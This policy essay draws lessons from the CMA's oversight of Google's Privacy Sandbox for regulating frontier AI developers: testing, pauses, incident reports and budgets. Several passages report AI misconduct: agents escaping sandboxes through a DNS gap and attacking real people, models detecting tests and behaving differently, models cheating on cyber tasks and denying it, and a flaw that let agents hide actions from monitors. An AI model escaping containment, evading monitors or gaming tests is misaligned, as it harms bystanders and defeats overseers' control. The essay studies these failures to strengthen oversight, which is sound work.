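Tests of dangerous abilities can themselves cause harm. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cybersecurity tests used their internet access to act against real people uninvolved in the task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening control of internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran. A regulator that demands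 realistic tests must make sure the testers can contain them.

### When the model notices the test

The companies in Google's experiment could tell that they were in a test, but the tools had no way to detect it. Topics followed the same rules in every browser that had it switched on. An AI model, however, may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

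A good test result is weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may be safe, or it may have detected signs of a test and given the answer that testers wanted. A reader of the results cannot tell which without more evidence.

A bad result is harder to dismiss. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines the incident at AISI in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through software they relied on. In simulated versions of the test, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

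Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This is good advice for a regulator because a developer will be tempted to dismiss a failure by claiming that the model had recognised the test. A model that mistakes a real situation for a test could do the same thing to a real company.

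Testers can try to measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by giving it the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once in a copy of a real working environment. If it behaves much better when the signs are obvious, its good results in ordinary tests deserve less trust. But if it behaves equally well both times, it may have detected that the realistic version was also a test.

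A regulator could also compare test results with the developer's logs of how its staff use the model. These logs record real work, so the model is less likely to treat it as a test. But this check may become less reliable. Monitors often read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

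### A revenue loss and a capability threshold

The Google experiment measured the money publishers actually received from different groups of browsers. The CMA could therefore responsibly conclude that, at the time of the tests, publishers would have earned substantially less without cookies, even with the new tools. All ten comparable testers found that revenue fell, although by different amounts.

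The CMA could not conclude from the experiment that every publisher would lose 30% if Google removed cookies from all of Chrome. It also could not use the results to judge whether a 30% loss was acceptable, because the commitments set no limit.

A capability threshold is defined by what a model could do, but test results depend on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a well-protected system on each independent attempt. A tester who tries once will probably report that the model can't break in. A tester who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing it succeed at least once. Better instructions, better tools or a version of the model with fewer safeguards could raise the chance further.

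Cheating also complicates the results. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in an AISI study of cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. A model that cheats may get a higher score than its hacking skills deserve, so testers have to check what the model did as well as whether it completed the task.

If a model completes a dangerous task without cheating, a regulator can conclude that it has that ability, at least under the conditions of the test. One success is enough to justify stronger safeguards, even if nine other teams failed to get the model to complete the task. But if ten teams measured the Privacy Sandbox's effect on publishers' revenue, one extreme result would be a reason to look for a mistake.

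If every team fails, the regulator can conclude only that those testers could not get the model to perform the task with the time, tools and access they had. This is useful if the testers had more of all three than a likely attacker. The threshold should therefore specify the effort as well as the task. For example, it could require no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts by a skilled team working for four weeks with the model's safeguards removed.

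A finding that an attack failed can go out of date even if the model never changes, because users may discover better ways to instruct the model or connect it to more powerful tools. A regulator that accepts such a finding as evidence of safety should keep the right to run the test again.

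## Setting reports, deadlines and a pause before launch

Test results and monitors' findings were useful to the CMA only if they arrived while Google could still change the design. The commitments therefore set a timetable of meetings and reports and required Google to wait before it removed the cookies.

### The reporting cycle

The text that Google signed created most of this timetable, and the CMA added regular public reports:

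| Item | Who supplied it | When | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status meeting | Google and the CMA | At least monthly until Google removed the cookies | Progress on the tools |
| Progress report | Google | Within three working days of the end of each quarter | Progress, new dates, and Google's responses to the CMA and outsiders |
| Compliance statement | Google's chief executive or a delegate | With the progress report | Whether Google had kept certain promises, with a list of any breaches |
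| Monitoring statement | ING, the monitoring trustee | Within three working days of the end of each quarter | ING's checks on the same promises |
| Public update | CMA | Usually the following month | The CMA's view of Google's compliance and of the tools |
| Breach notice | Google | Within five working days of becoming aware of a breach | What had happened and for how long |

Google had only three working days to report on a whole quarter, so it had to keep its records up to date. The report had to list every concern the CMA had raised and how Google had dealt with it, which made awkward questions harder to drop.

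A named person had to sign the compliance statement for each of the three Google companies that gave the commitments. A senior manager who has to sign has a reason to ask staff difficult questions first. But the statement covered only the promises that ING monitored, such as the data limits and the ban on self-preferencing, so nobody signed for the promises on testing or consulting the industry.

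A footnote also loosened the deadline for reporting breaches by allowing Google a reasonable period, normally up to 10 working days, to decide whether something was a breach. Google could therefore take 15 working days, or three weeks, from learning what its staff had done to telling the CMA. That delay was probably acceptable for a misuse of advertising data.

The CMA summarised its view in a dashboard, a table that rated Google's compliance with each part of the commitments and showed how much attention the CMA was giving that part. For the last quarter of 2023, the CMA (2024) marked Google "compliant" in all six areas. The same report listed several competition concerns that Google had to resolve before it could remove the cookies. The CMA explained that "compliant" meant Google had followed the required process, not that the CMA was happy with the design.

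### One complaint and what became of it

One of those concerns involved Protected Audience, the tool that ran advertising auctions inside the browser. Several selling platforms could each hold an auction and send their winners to a final one. On most sites, Google Ad Manager, which publishers used to choose the winning advertisement, would run the final auction, and Google's own advertising exchange would compete in it. Rivals complained that Google would hold both roles.

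Google answered in its published feedback reports that Ad Manager would not show one participant's bid to another before the auction finished. This ruled out one obvious way to cheat, but Google would still run the final auction.

In January 2024 the CMA put Ad Manager first in its list of key concerns. It said it was exploring the risks in how Ad Manager used Protected Audience, and how Google could resolve them. It had raised its concerns with Google, and asked the public to comment by 27 February so it could report on progress at the end of April. In its April report, the CMA still treated the matter as unresolved. In July Google dropped its plan to remove the cookies, and the CMA never reached a final view.

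Google therefore responded to the complaint with an assurance about its behaviour, but made no design change that settled the concern. The reports let outsiders see that the question was still open, which was useful to companies deciding whether to invest in the tool. However, the reports set no deadline for answering it.

The CMA could have set such a date with a formal written notice, which would have given Google 20 working days to resolve the concern. By January 2024, almost two years into the commitments, the CMA had sent no notices. It preferred to settle concerns through discussion, and it still had a stronger deadline available, the pause before Google removed the cookies.

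### How the standstill worked

The commitments called this pause a standstill period. It would have worked as follows:

1. Google finished testing the tools, both separately and together.
2. Google told the CMA that it intended to remove third-party cookies, and a wait of at least 60 days began.
3. The CMA could add another 60 days, making 120. Google could also lengthen the wait.
4. After consulting the ICO, the CMA could tell Google that competition concerns remained, and Google had to work with it to resolve them.
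5. If they failed to resolve the concerns in time, the CMA could reopen the case. Otherwise Google could remove the cookies.

Google did not need the CMA's approval and could have gone ahead on day 61 if the CMA had done nothing. The CMA wrote in January 2024 that Google "cannot proceed" until it had resolved the concerns, but this was slightly stronger than the text of the commitments. In the same report, the CMA explained that it would expect to reopen the investigation if Google went ahead anyway.

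The commitments made it easier for the CMA to reopen the case. Google agreed in advance that if concerns remained after the standstill, the CMA would have reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances had changed materially, so the CMA would not have had to show this first.

The CMA planned to use the standstill to assess the test results, its own analysis and the industry's comments. Google had to keep publishers' revenue losses as low as possible while allowing for privacy and data protection law, but the CMA did not intend to insist on no losses at all. The CMA also expected Google to give assurances about its future conduct, which the CMA would monitor after the cookies had gone.

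Google alone decided when the standstill began. The CMA could not start it early to force a decision, or pause it if Google's evidence was incomplete. The CMA tried to resolve as much as possible beforehand, so that Google could remove the cookies without further delay. But officials had to prepare for a date that Google could keep moving, and Google never gave notice.

An AI regulator should keep some control over the timing of the wait before launch. The wait could begin only when the regulator confirms that it has received all the agreed evidence, and pause if the developer changes the model or fails to answer a question. The regulator would also need a deadline for that confirmation, or it could delay a model indefinitely by continuing to ask for documents.

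### The same clock at an AI developer

OpenAI's releases in 2026 show how long these periods are by the standards of AI. On 26 June the company confirmed the restricted release of GPT-5.6. Suppose that the model had instead been subject to the Google timetable from that day, and that OpenAI and a regulator had needed the full 20 working days to settle a dispute about testing:

| Step | With a 60-day standstill | With a 120-day standstill |
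|---|---|---|
| Dispute about testing begins | 26 June | 26 June |
| Dispute ends after 20 working days | 24 July | 24 July |
| Earliest release | 22 September | 21 November |
| Total delay | 88 days | 148 days |

According to its *Safety* news page, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, on 5 November. That was 132 days after the starting date in the table. With the longer standstill, GPT-5.6 would have come out 16 days after GPT-6 Cyber did. This comparison favours the timetable, because any other model that OpenAI released between those dates would make the intervals between releases shorter. The table also leaves out the time needed to run the tests.

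A 148-day delay would not necessarily reduce the number of models released in a year, since a developer could have several models waiting at once. But the regulator would have to review them at the same time. If five developers each released a model every 132 days, three to six reviews would be open on an average day. Even if standard tests made the first 20 working days unnecessary, the remaining 60 to 120 days would be a large part of the time a model is the newest available.

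The timing of the standstill is a bigger problem. Google's plan would have hurt publishers when Chrome removed the cookies for the public, so it made sense to put the standstill just before that date. But an AI developer's staff can use a model for months before its release, including to write code or help train its successor. A standstill tied to public release would not restrict this internal use, and could even encourage more of it while customers waited.

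OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and reached the internet from a restricted environment that September, while the company was training or testing them. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. A regulator therefore needs a pause before internal use. It also needs a way to stop training if something goes wrong, because a pause before internal use would have come too late for these two incidents.

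### Scheduled reports and incident reports

Current AI laws combine reports due at fixed intervals with reports that follow an event:

| Rules | On a schedule | After an event |
|---|---|---|
| Google's UK commitments | Quarterly reports | Breaches within five working days of Google becoming aware |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Updated safety report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
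| California's SB 53 | Summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Periodic reports similar to California's | Safety incidents within 72 hours |

In the EU, the Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the voluntary Code sets specific deadlines. Under the Code, a developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, such as damage to health or property. It then sends further reports until the matter is closed. Reporting in stages is more sensible than a single deadline, because officials can act on a short first report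 while the developer is still investigating.

Quarterly reports suited the Privacy Sandbox, which took years to develop, but they would be too slow as the main source of information about a frontier model. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and another model got online. In the same period, OpenAI paused some training and decided that Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber capability. A regulator that relied on a report at the end of September would have read about all these events at once.

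Scheduled reports are still useful because they arrive even when the developer thinks nothing is wrong. They can also show slow changes that no single incident would reveal, such as monitoring that covers a smaller share of internal use each quarter. Like Google's reports, they should list the regulator's earlier concerns and what the developer has done about each.

Incident reports have a different weakness, since the developer must notice the incident and decide that it qualifies. A deadline of 72 hours or 15 days does little good if it starts only when the company looks at its logs. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics in June. The authorities heard about it in September. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began a broad review of its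 models' activity, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. California's law covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and cases where a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that gets online and does little harm could fall outside this definition, but a regulator would want to know about it because the next model might use the same gap to do something worse. The law should require developers to report serious failures of containment or monitoring, whether or not anyone was hurt. It should also copy the footnote in Google's commitments that limited how long the company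 could spend deciding whether something counted.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model was working on a question in an environment that was supposed to keep it offline. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, TechSpot reports.

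OpenAI responded by suspending training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run with better alignment. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that internal use of the most advanced models also resumed.

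This was OpenAI's second pause in three months. In August it had announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy, and it kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller tests. A developer can therefore stop both frontier training and internal use, and can restart training after days or weeks, so companies could not credibly tell a regulator that this was technically impossible.

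Stopping a single job quickly is a separate problem. In November OpenAI introduced a central system for tracking and stopping models across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. It is designed to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it fails itself. If the system had been in place in September and worked as described, the run could have ended less than a minute after someone decided to stop it.

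The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem or decide what to do. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If staff could not rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes, they were expected to pause the activity. Monitoring can also miss things. According to BNN Bloomberg, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards in use, but the two organisations had not verified this.

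A regulator could ask for a live demonstration instead of relying on the developer's figures. Without warning, it could choose a harmless job, order the developer to stop it, and measure the time until the last output. It should repeat the test with part of the system switched off, since the automatic shutdown failed when OpenAI needed it in September.

### Why a compulsory pause would be harder

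OpenAI chose when and why to pause training, and it could decide without outside approval when the work was safe enough to resume. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed 22 days earlier.

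The pause is therefore weak evidence of how a developer would behave if it thought a regulator was wrong. Such a developer might go to court, describe some of its training as safety research, or move work to computers that the regulator did not know about. It might also report incidents more slowly if any report could lead to a stoppage. OpenAI had no reason to do any of this in September because it was enforcing its own decision.

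The pause was also short, as OpenAI resumed training 11 days after the model's escape. Google's standstill would have lasted at least 60 days. Managers who accept a short delay to fix a known fault may resist a 120-day delay while officials look for undiscovered faults. A compulsory pause would need an independent way to confirm that training had stopped, such as records of computer use that the developer could not edit.

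Deciding what has to stop is also difficult. OpenAI's September suspension included evaluations, which companies use to check whether a repair has worked. In August, it gave safety and alignment work priority when moving jobs to more secure computers. A compulsory pause should allow similar exceptions, but the regulator would have to approve each one. Otherwise, a developer could continue ordinary training by labelling it as exempt work.

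### What a delay costs and what it can buy

Developers have a serious case against long pauses. OpenAI reported that the security work it began after the Hugging Face attack caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Delay can also harm the public. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. The agents that tested its containment in September found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run code on other people's systems. The root cause had been fixed in Brotli's source code in February, but nobody had known the flaw was a security problem or released a new version. A new version came out after OpenAI reported the flaw. A rule that kept such models switched off would also have delayed that discovery.

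A uniform pause may also penalise a company that is more careful than its rivals. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that its safeguards prevent behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. If this were true, making Anthropic wait because of OpenAI's failures would achieve little. But TechSpot reports that Anthropic has admitted its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, so a regulator should check the argument before accepting it.

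A long pause that applied only to American companies could also give Chinese developers time to catch up. Condon reports that President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it was ahead. An American company that paused alone could lose ground to its domestic rivals too, but a compulsory pause would bind them all. It would also mean that rivals didn't need to agree on a pause among themselves. Calls for a slowdown by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have already helped to provoke an antitrust lawsuit.

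The safety case for a pause is that some harm cannot be undone, while a company can usually recover from a delay. If waiting cost a developer $50 million a day, a 60-day pause would cost $3 billion. That would be worth paying if the pause reduced the chance of a $3 trillion catastrophe by one in a thousand. Nobody can estimate that reduction reliably, and a regulator could justify almost any delay by assuming a large enough disaster. A regulator can more easily ask what people will do during the pause. OpenAI used its short pause in September to find and fix flaws that it had not known about. A 60-day pause with no new tests would cost more and improve safety much less.

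The length of a pause should therefore depend on how long the necessary work takes. A regulator could require a short minimum wait before internal use, and end the pause once the developer had produced the agreed evidence and fixed any serious faults. The regulator would have a deadline for deciding whether the evidence was complete, and the developer could appeal the decision. A company with safeguards as good as Anthropic believes its own to be would then be delayed by only a few days.

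## Finding the staff and the money

Agreed tests, outside monitors and short deadlines are useful only if the regulator has enough skilled people to keep up with the company. In the Google case, the public, Google and the rest of the advertising industry each bore part of the cost.

### Who paid for the supervision of Google

UK taxpayers paid for the CMA's staff. The CMA's accounts break down spending by area of work rather than by case, so any estimate of the cost of supervising Google has to rely on other evidence. Digiday's *Google may have to play nice in W3C-hosted Privacy Sandbox* reports that in June 2021 a CMA director described the work as "a substantial investment" that included data scientists. Hunt (2022) reports in *The technology-led transformation of competition and consumer agencies* that the case team included three technologists a year later. Hunt founded and led the CMA's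 data and technology unit, which had almost 50 people at the time.

The CMA spent £115.3 million in 2022–23 and had 928 staff at the end of that year, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026*. That is about £124,000 per person, so the three technologists would have cost roughly £370,000 a year. If the whole team, including lawyers and economists, had 15 people, which is a guess, it would have cost nearly £1.9 million a year, or about £7 million over the life of the commitments. Even a team twice that size would have cost little compared with the money at stake. Hunt estimated that advertisers worldwide spent at least $150 billion a year through Chrome on open display advertising, the kind that appears on ordinary websites.

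The ICO also contributed staff time. In a joint statement, the CMA and ICO (2021) said the ICO would consider the data protection side of the case.

Google paid ING and S-RM, ran the largest experiment, kept the records that the monitors read, and wrote a report every quarter. It would have had to pay for most of the engineering anyway, so only the extra work counts as a cost of supervision. Some of that work continued after it had served its purpose. Google's *Privacy Sandbox Progress Report* (2025) is dated 29 July 2025, a year after Google gave up its plan to remove the cookies.

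Other companies paid for their own part in the process. By April 2023 the CMA had spoken to more than 40 firms and groups, according to its *Google's Privacy Sandbox commitments* (2023). The two consultations on accepting the commitments drew 74 written responses, and the proposal to release Google from them drew another 15. "A lot of people were writing a lot of reports," according to AdExchanger's *The CMA Wants To Wash Its Hands Of The Privacy Sandbox*. The 24 businesses that submitted test results spent the most, because they had to adapt their systems to tools that might never replace cookies.

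It is difficult to say whether the result was worth the money. The CMA (2026) estimates that its work as a whole saved consumers about £25 for every £1 it spent over three years, but it keeps its estimates for individual cases confidential.

### Which skills the CMA had, borrowed or bought

| Expertise | What the CMA needed it for | Where the CMA got it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition law and economics | Judging harm to Google's rivals | Its own staff |
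| Browser engineering | Understanding what the new tools did | Its own technologists, and companies that used the tools |
| Advertising auctions | Finding ways Google could favour itself | An earlier CMA study, S-RM and the industry |
| Experimental statistics | Designing tests and interpreting results | Its own economists and data scientists, with some analysis from academics |
| Data systems | Checking who could use data inside Google | S-RM, at Google's expense |
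| Privacy | Judging the effects on Chrome's users | The ICO |

When the CMA opened its Privacy Sandbox investigation in 2021, some officials already understood the market from earlier work. The CMA had set up its data and technology unit in February 2019, and that July it began a year-long study of digital advertising. A data engineer in the unit wrote an appendix on how companies track people online, which later case teams used.

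The CMA still needed help from the industry. The director of its Digital Markets Unit called information from insiders a critical part of the assessment, according to AdExchanger's *The UK’s CMA Wants Ad Tech To Spill All The Tea*. This information cost little but came from companies with a stake in the outcome, so the CMA needed enough expertise of its own to judge it.

Hunt accepts that a lawyer or economist could have learned the technology, but argues that technologists understood it faster and better. He also says that in some other CMA cases his staff realised during a meeting that a company was making technically misleading statements. Hunt had an obvious interest in praising his own unit, but his point is good. A consultant who reads the minutes a week later cannot ask follow-up questions during the meeting. A regulator can buy specialist help for particular jobs, but it needs some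 engineers of its own at meetings with companies.

### The people an AI supervisor would need

An AI supervisor would need machine learning engineers to understand how a developer trains and monitors its models, and people who can design evaluations and interpret the results statistically. It would need security specialists to check whether a model could escape its test environment or a thief could copy its weights. Experts in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry would have to judge whether answers that sound dangerous really are. It would also need lawyers and investigators.

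Arnao and colleagues recommend that the committee overseeing Google's search business hire engineers with hands-on experience, rather than only people who have managed engineers. Such engineers can tell whether a company is right when it says a request is technically impossible. Arnao and colleagues also recommend hiring people who have run investigations. Both kinds of experience would be just as useful for overseeing an AI developer.

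The supervisor could borrow some of these people, much as the CMA relied on the ICO for privacy. It might need a biologist from a government laboratory for only a few weeks per model. It would need machine learning engineers every day, so it would have to employ them. It could buy some testing from private firms, but would have to check that they were not also seeking work from the developer.

The UK's AI Security Institute already has many of these skills. It has more than 100 technical staff, and its leaders include people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also recruits managers for particular dangers. In the summer of 2026, the institute advertised for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* and a *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*.

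AISI's budget will not grow with its work. DSIT, the government department that funds it, allocated £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. If prices rise by 2% a year, the last of those £60 million budgets will buy about 6% less than the first. Testing may also be getting more expensive. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

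The equivalent bodies elsewhere have different jobs. When the European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, but they cover the whole AI Act and the promotion of AI as well as frontier models. In the same year, the US Congress provided up to $10 million for what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both bodies have since taken on more work, so these figures reflect only their initial resources.

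Pay is a serious problem for all of them. Most of AISI's offers for technical jobs are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, plus a generous pension. Leading AI developers advertise research jobs with salaries of several hundred thousand dollars and usually add shares. AISI has still hired good people, partly because it offers interesting research and influence over government policy. A supervisor might find this harder, because few researchers would take a large pay cut to check whether a developer's usage logs match its approvals.

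Security rules narrow the choice further. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, but the usual clearances require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest level usually requires ten. An engineer who has just moved from California could join the institute but might have to wait years to see its most sensitive material.

### What bank supervision suggests about team size

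US bank supervision is a useful comparison because the Federal Reserve assigns a permanent team to each of the largest financial companies. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how its New York branch did this in 2014. Each team had 8 to 21 people, and the average was 12. Some members studied the company's finances, while others studied its main businesses or how its managers ran it.

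Specialists in particular risks, such as loans or computer failures, added an average of nine people per company, bringing the full average to about 21 full-time-equivalent staff. These people relied on colleagues who compared companies, wrote policy and trained new examiners. The New York branch had about 675 supervision staff, including those who covered smaller firms.

Before 2011, the risk specialists moved from company to company as projects required. The Federal Reserve then began attaching them to one company for longer, so that they would understand how its risks related to its business. Eisenbach and colleagues found that the share of risk staff who spent at least two-thirds of their time on one company rose from under 5% to over 30%, though most still divided their time. An AI supervisor could similarly attach engineers to one developer and share biologists among several.

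Supervising an AI developer might take a smaller team than supervising a large bank, because most developers have far fewer employees and legal entities. But the work could also be harder, because banks report their finances in standard forms, while an AI supervisor would often have to design a new test before it could measure anything. About 20 people per developer is a reasonable starting point.

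### A budget for five developers

The following budget is for an imaginary UK supervisor of five frontier developers. The assumptions are deliberately simple:

- **Staff:** 20 people for each developer and 50 shared specialists, lawyers and managers, making 150.
- **Pay:** £200,000 per person, including pension and employment taxes. This allows for salaries near the top of AISI's usual range.
- **Overheads:** £100,000 per person for offices, equipment and support staff. The CMA's overheads in 2024–25 were similar in proportion, at about 51% of staff costs.
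- **Computing:** £5 million per developer. This would pay for full tests of two models a year, each with 25 tasks, 1,000 attempts per task and an average cost of £100 per attempt.
- **Security:** £10 million for vetting, secure rooms and isolated computers.

Staff would cost £30 million a year, overheads £15 million, computing £25 million and security £10 million. The total is £80 million, or £16 million per developer. This would be on top of AISI's £60 million unless the supervisor took over some of AISI's testing.

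Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others alone:

| Assumption | Low | Central | High | Total budget, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff per developer | 10 | 20 | 40 | £65 million to £110 million |
| Pay and related costs per person | £140,000 | £200,000 | £500,000 | £71 million to £125 million |
| Computing per attempt | £10 | £100 | £1,000 | £57.5 million to £305 million |
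| Security | £5 million | £10 million | £30 million | £75 million to £100 million |

The ends of the staff range are close to the extremes at the New York Fed, where the smallest team and smallest group of risk specialists would total 10 people and the largest of each would total 39. The low pay figure is near the middle of AISI's range once pension and tax are added. The high figure is closer to what developers offer, and a US supervisor might need to pay it to recruit in San Francisco.

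The total cost depends most on computing, because the cost of an attempt could easily vary by a factor of 100. A model might answer a chemistry question in seconds but spend days trying to break into a well-protected network. A regulator that tried to save money by stopping each attempt early could miss the most dangerous abilities.

The regulator can avoid much of this expense by making developers run the tests on their own computers, as Google ran the CMA's experiment in its own browser. That would cut the central budget to about £55 million, plus some computing for the supervisor to analyse logs and results. Developers would pay only what the computing cost them, rather than the price they charge customers. However, the supervisor must set the number and length of the attempts, because a developer that could choose them would save money by running a weaker test and would be more likely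 to pass it.

With computing out of the budget, pay becomes the most important uncertainty. Hiring fewer people at civil service salaries would save money, but the savings would be worth little if the regulator could not recruit anyone who understands how developers train models.

### Taxpayers, a levy or direct payment

Taxpayers can fund a regulator without it taking money from the companies it supervises, but governments can cut its budget for reasons unrelated to its work. The CMA's staff fell from about 1,130 in March 2025 to about 1,001 a year later, after a voluntary exit scheme. Staffing in its Digital Markets Unit fell by 16% between the start of 2025, when it gained new powers over large technology companies, and March 2026 (Menon, 2026, *Digital markets unit at UK’s CMA has shrunk since getting powers*).

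A levy makes supervised companies pay for their supervision. The UK introduced one for companies with strategic market status (SMS), the designation that lets the CMA set rules for their conduct under the 2024 Act. The levy would not have covered the Privacy Sandbox case, because the CMA's *SMS levy rules* limit it to work under that Act, and the CMA supervised Google under the 1998 Act.

The CMA's *The SMS Levy Rules* (2025) estimates the cost of this work at around £20 million a year. The CMA charges for the hours staff record on their timesheets, for outside goods and services, and for overheads. It then divides the total equally among the designated companies, adjusting for any that were designated for only part of the year. Google and Apple shared the first bill, which was £6.8 million for October 2025 to March 2026. Google has two designated activities and Apple has one, but this does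 not affect their shares.

Some companies objected that an equal split ignores how much work each of them creates. The CMA replied that its work often concerns several companies at once and that the amount varies from year to year. An equal split was also easier to predict. Companies also asked for the right to appoint their own auditors, but the CMA refused, saying that the National Audit Office already checks its accounts and that further audits would add costs.

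The levy does not protect supervision from budget cuts, because the money goes to the Treasury and the government still sets the CMA's budget. Ministers can therefore reduce the number of people doing the work even when companies pay its full cost. An AI supervisor should be able to keep its levy, within a limit that Parliament sets several years ahead. Without that limit, the regulator would set its own income and have little reason to control its costs.

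If a company challenges its designation, the CMA does not bill it until the appeal ends. Until then, the companies already designated pay its share, and they get the money back if the challenge fails. Under the same rule, a new AI developer could appeal to make its rivals pay for its supervision for a year or more. An AI levy could instead charge the developer up front and refund it if the appeal succeeded.

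Google paid ING and S-RM directly. Direct payment gives a company some influence over its monitor, so it works better for resources than for salaries. A developer can provide computing, a secure room and a copy of its logs without affecting anyone's career. A levy is a better way to pay the supervisor's staff, because their salaries then do not depend on any one developer's goodwill.

### Whether the cost would favour large developers

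Compliance often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. The central budget includes £25 million for shared staff and security, regardless of the number of developers, plus £11 million for each developer. Split equally, the total comes to £23.5 million each for two developers, £16 million each for five and £13.5 million each for ten. Several companies raised a similar problem with the CMA's levy, saying it was unfair for the first few designated companies to bear the full cost.

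At an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, £16 million is about $21 million. That is roughly 4% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year, the level at which most of the duties in California's SB 53 begin, but 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion. Charging every developer the same levy could therefore help established companies by making it more expensive for others to catch up.

The usual reply is that very few companies would be covered, and that a company able to train a frontier model can afford the supervision. This is mostly right, and a start-up that builds products on someone else's model would pay nothing. But a new laboratory that has spent its investors' money on computing and has few customers yet may find it harder to pay.

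A better split would solve much of the problem. If four developers each earned $50 billion from AI and a fifth earned $500 million, they could divide the £25 million of shared costs equally and the other £55 million in proportion to their AI revenue. The smallest developer would pay about £5.1 million, or 1.3% of its revenue, and each of the others would pay under £19 million. The CMA decided against using revenue for its own levy, partly because a company may earn much of it abroad or from unrelated products. An AI levy could reduce the second problem by counting only revenue from AI models, so that Google would not pay more for its advertising revenue.

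Developers would also have costs beyond the levy. Each would need staff to answer the supervisor's questions, and taking them away from other work would affect a small company more than a large one. The cost of monitoring, however, grows with the amount of training, so a developer that trains less would spend less on it.

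## How the Google case ended and what that shows

In April 2024 Google still expected to remove third-party cookies. Google (2024) wrote in its quarterly report that it would start early in 2025, "assuming we can reach an agreement" with the regulators, but it never started removing them.

### From removal to a prompt, and then to neither

Chavez, who ran the Privacy Sandbox at Google, announced the first change in *A new path for Privacy Sandbox on the web* on 22 July 2024. Chrome would ask users whether to keep third-party cookies, and their choice would apply to all their browsing. He explained that moving away from cookies would take a lot of work by many companies and would affect everyone in online advertising.

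The CMA then decided that the commitments, written for the removal of cookies, also covered a prompt, because a prompt was still a way of withdrawing cookies even if users made the final decision. If most people had refused cookies, advertisers would have lost most of them. The CMA asked the industry for its views that summer. In September it said its competition concerns remained and the commitments would need updating.

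The talks on new terms continued until at least February 2025. Some companies wanted Google to test the prompt on the market and have rules in place for running the system before introducing the prompt everywhere. In its last published update report, in November 2024, the CMA thought that Google's proposed rules could settle many of the open questions if Google finished them and carried them out properly (CMA, 2024). For the final eleven months of the commitments, outsiders had only Google's quarterly reports and short notices from the CMA.

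Google and the CMA never announced a revised text. One ad tech firm later told the CMA it understood that Google had rebuffed an attempt to agree one. The CMA replied that the talks had been about the prompt and had lost their purpose when Google dropped it. That reply doesn't show how close the two sides had come to a deal.

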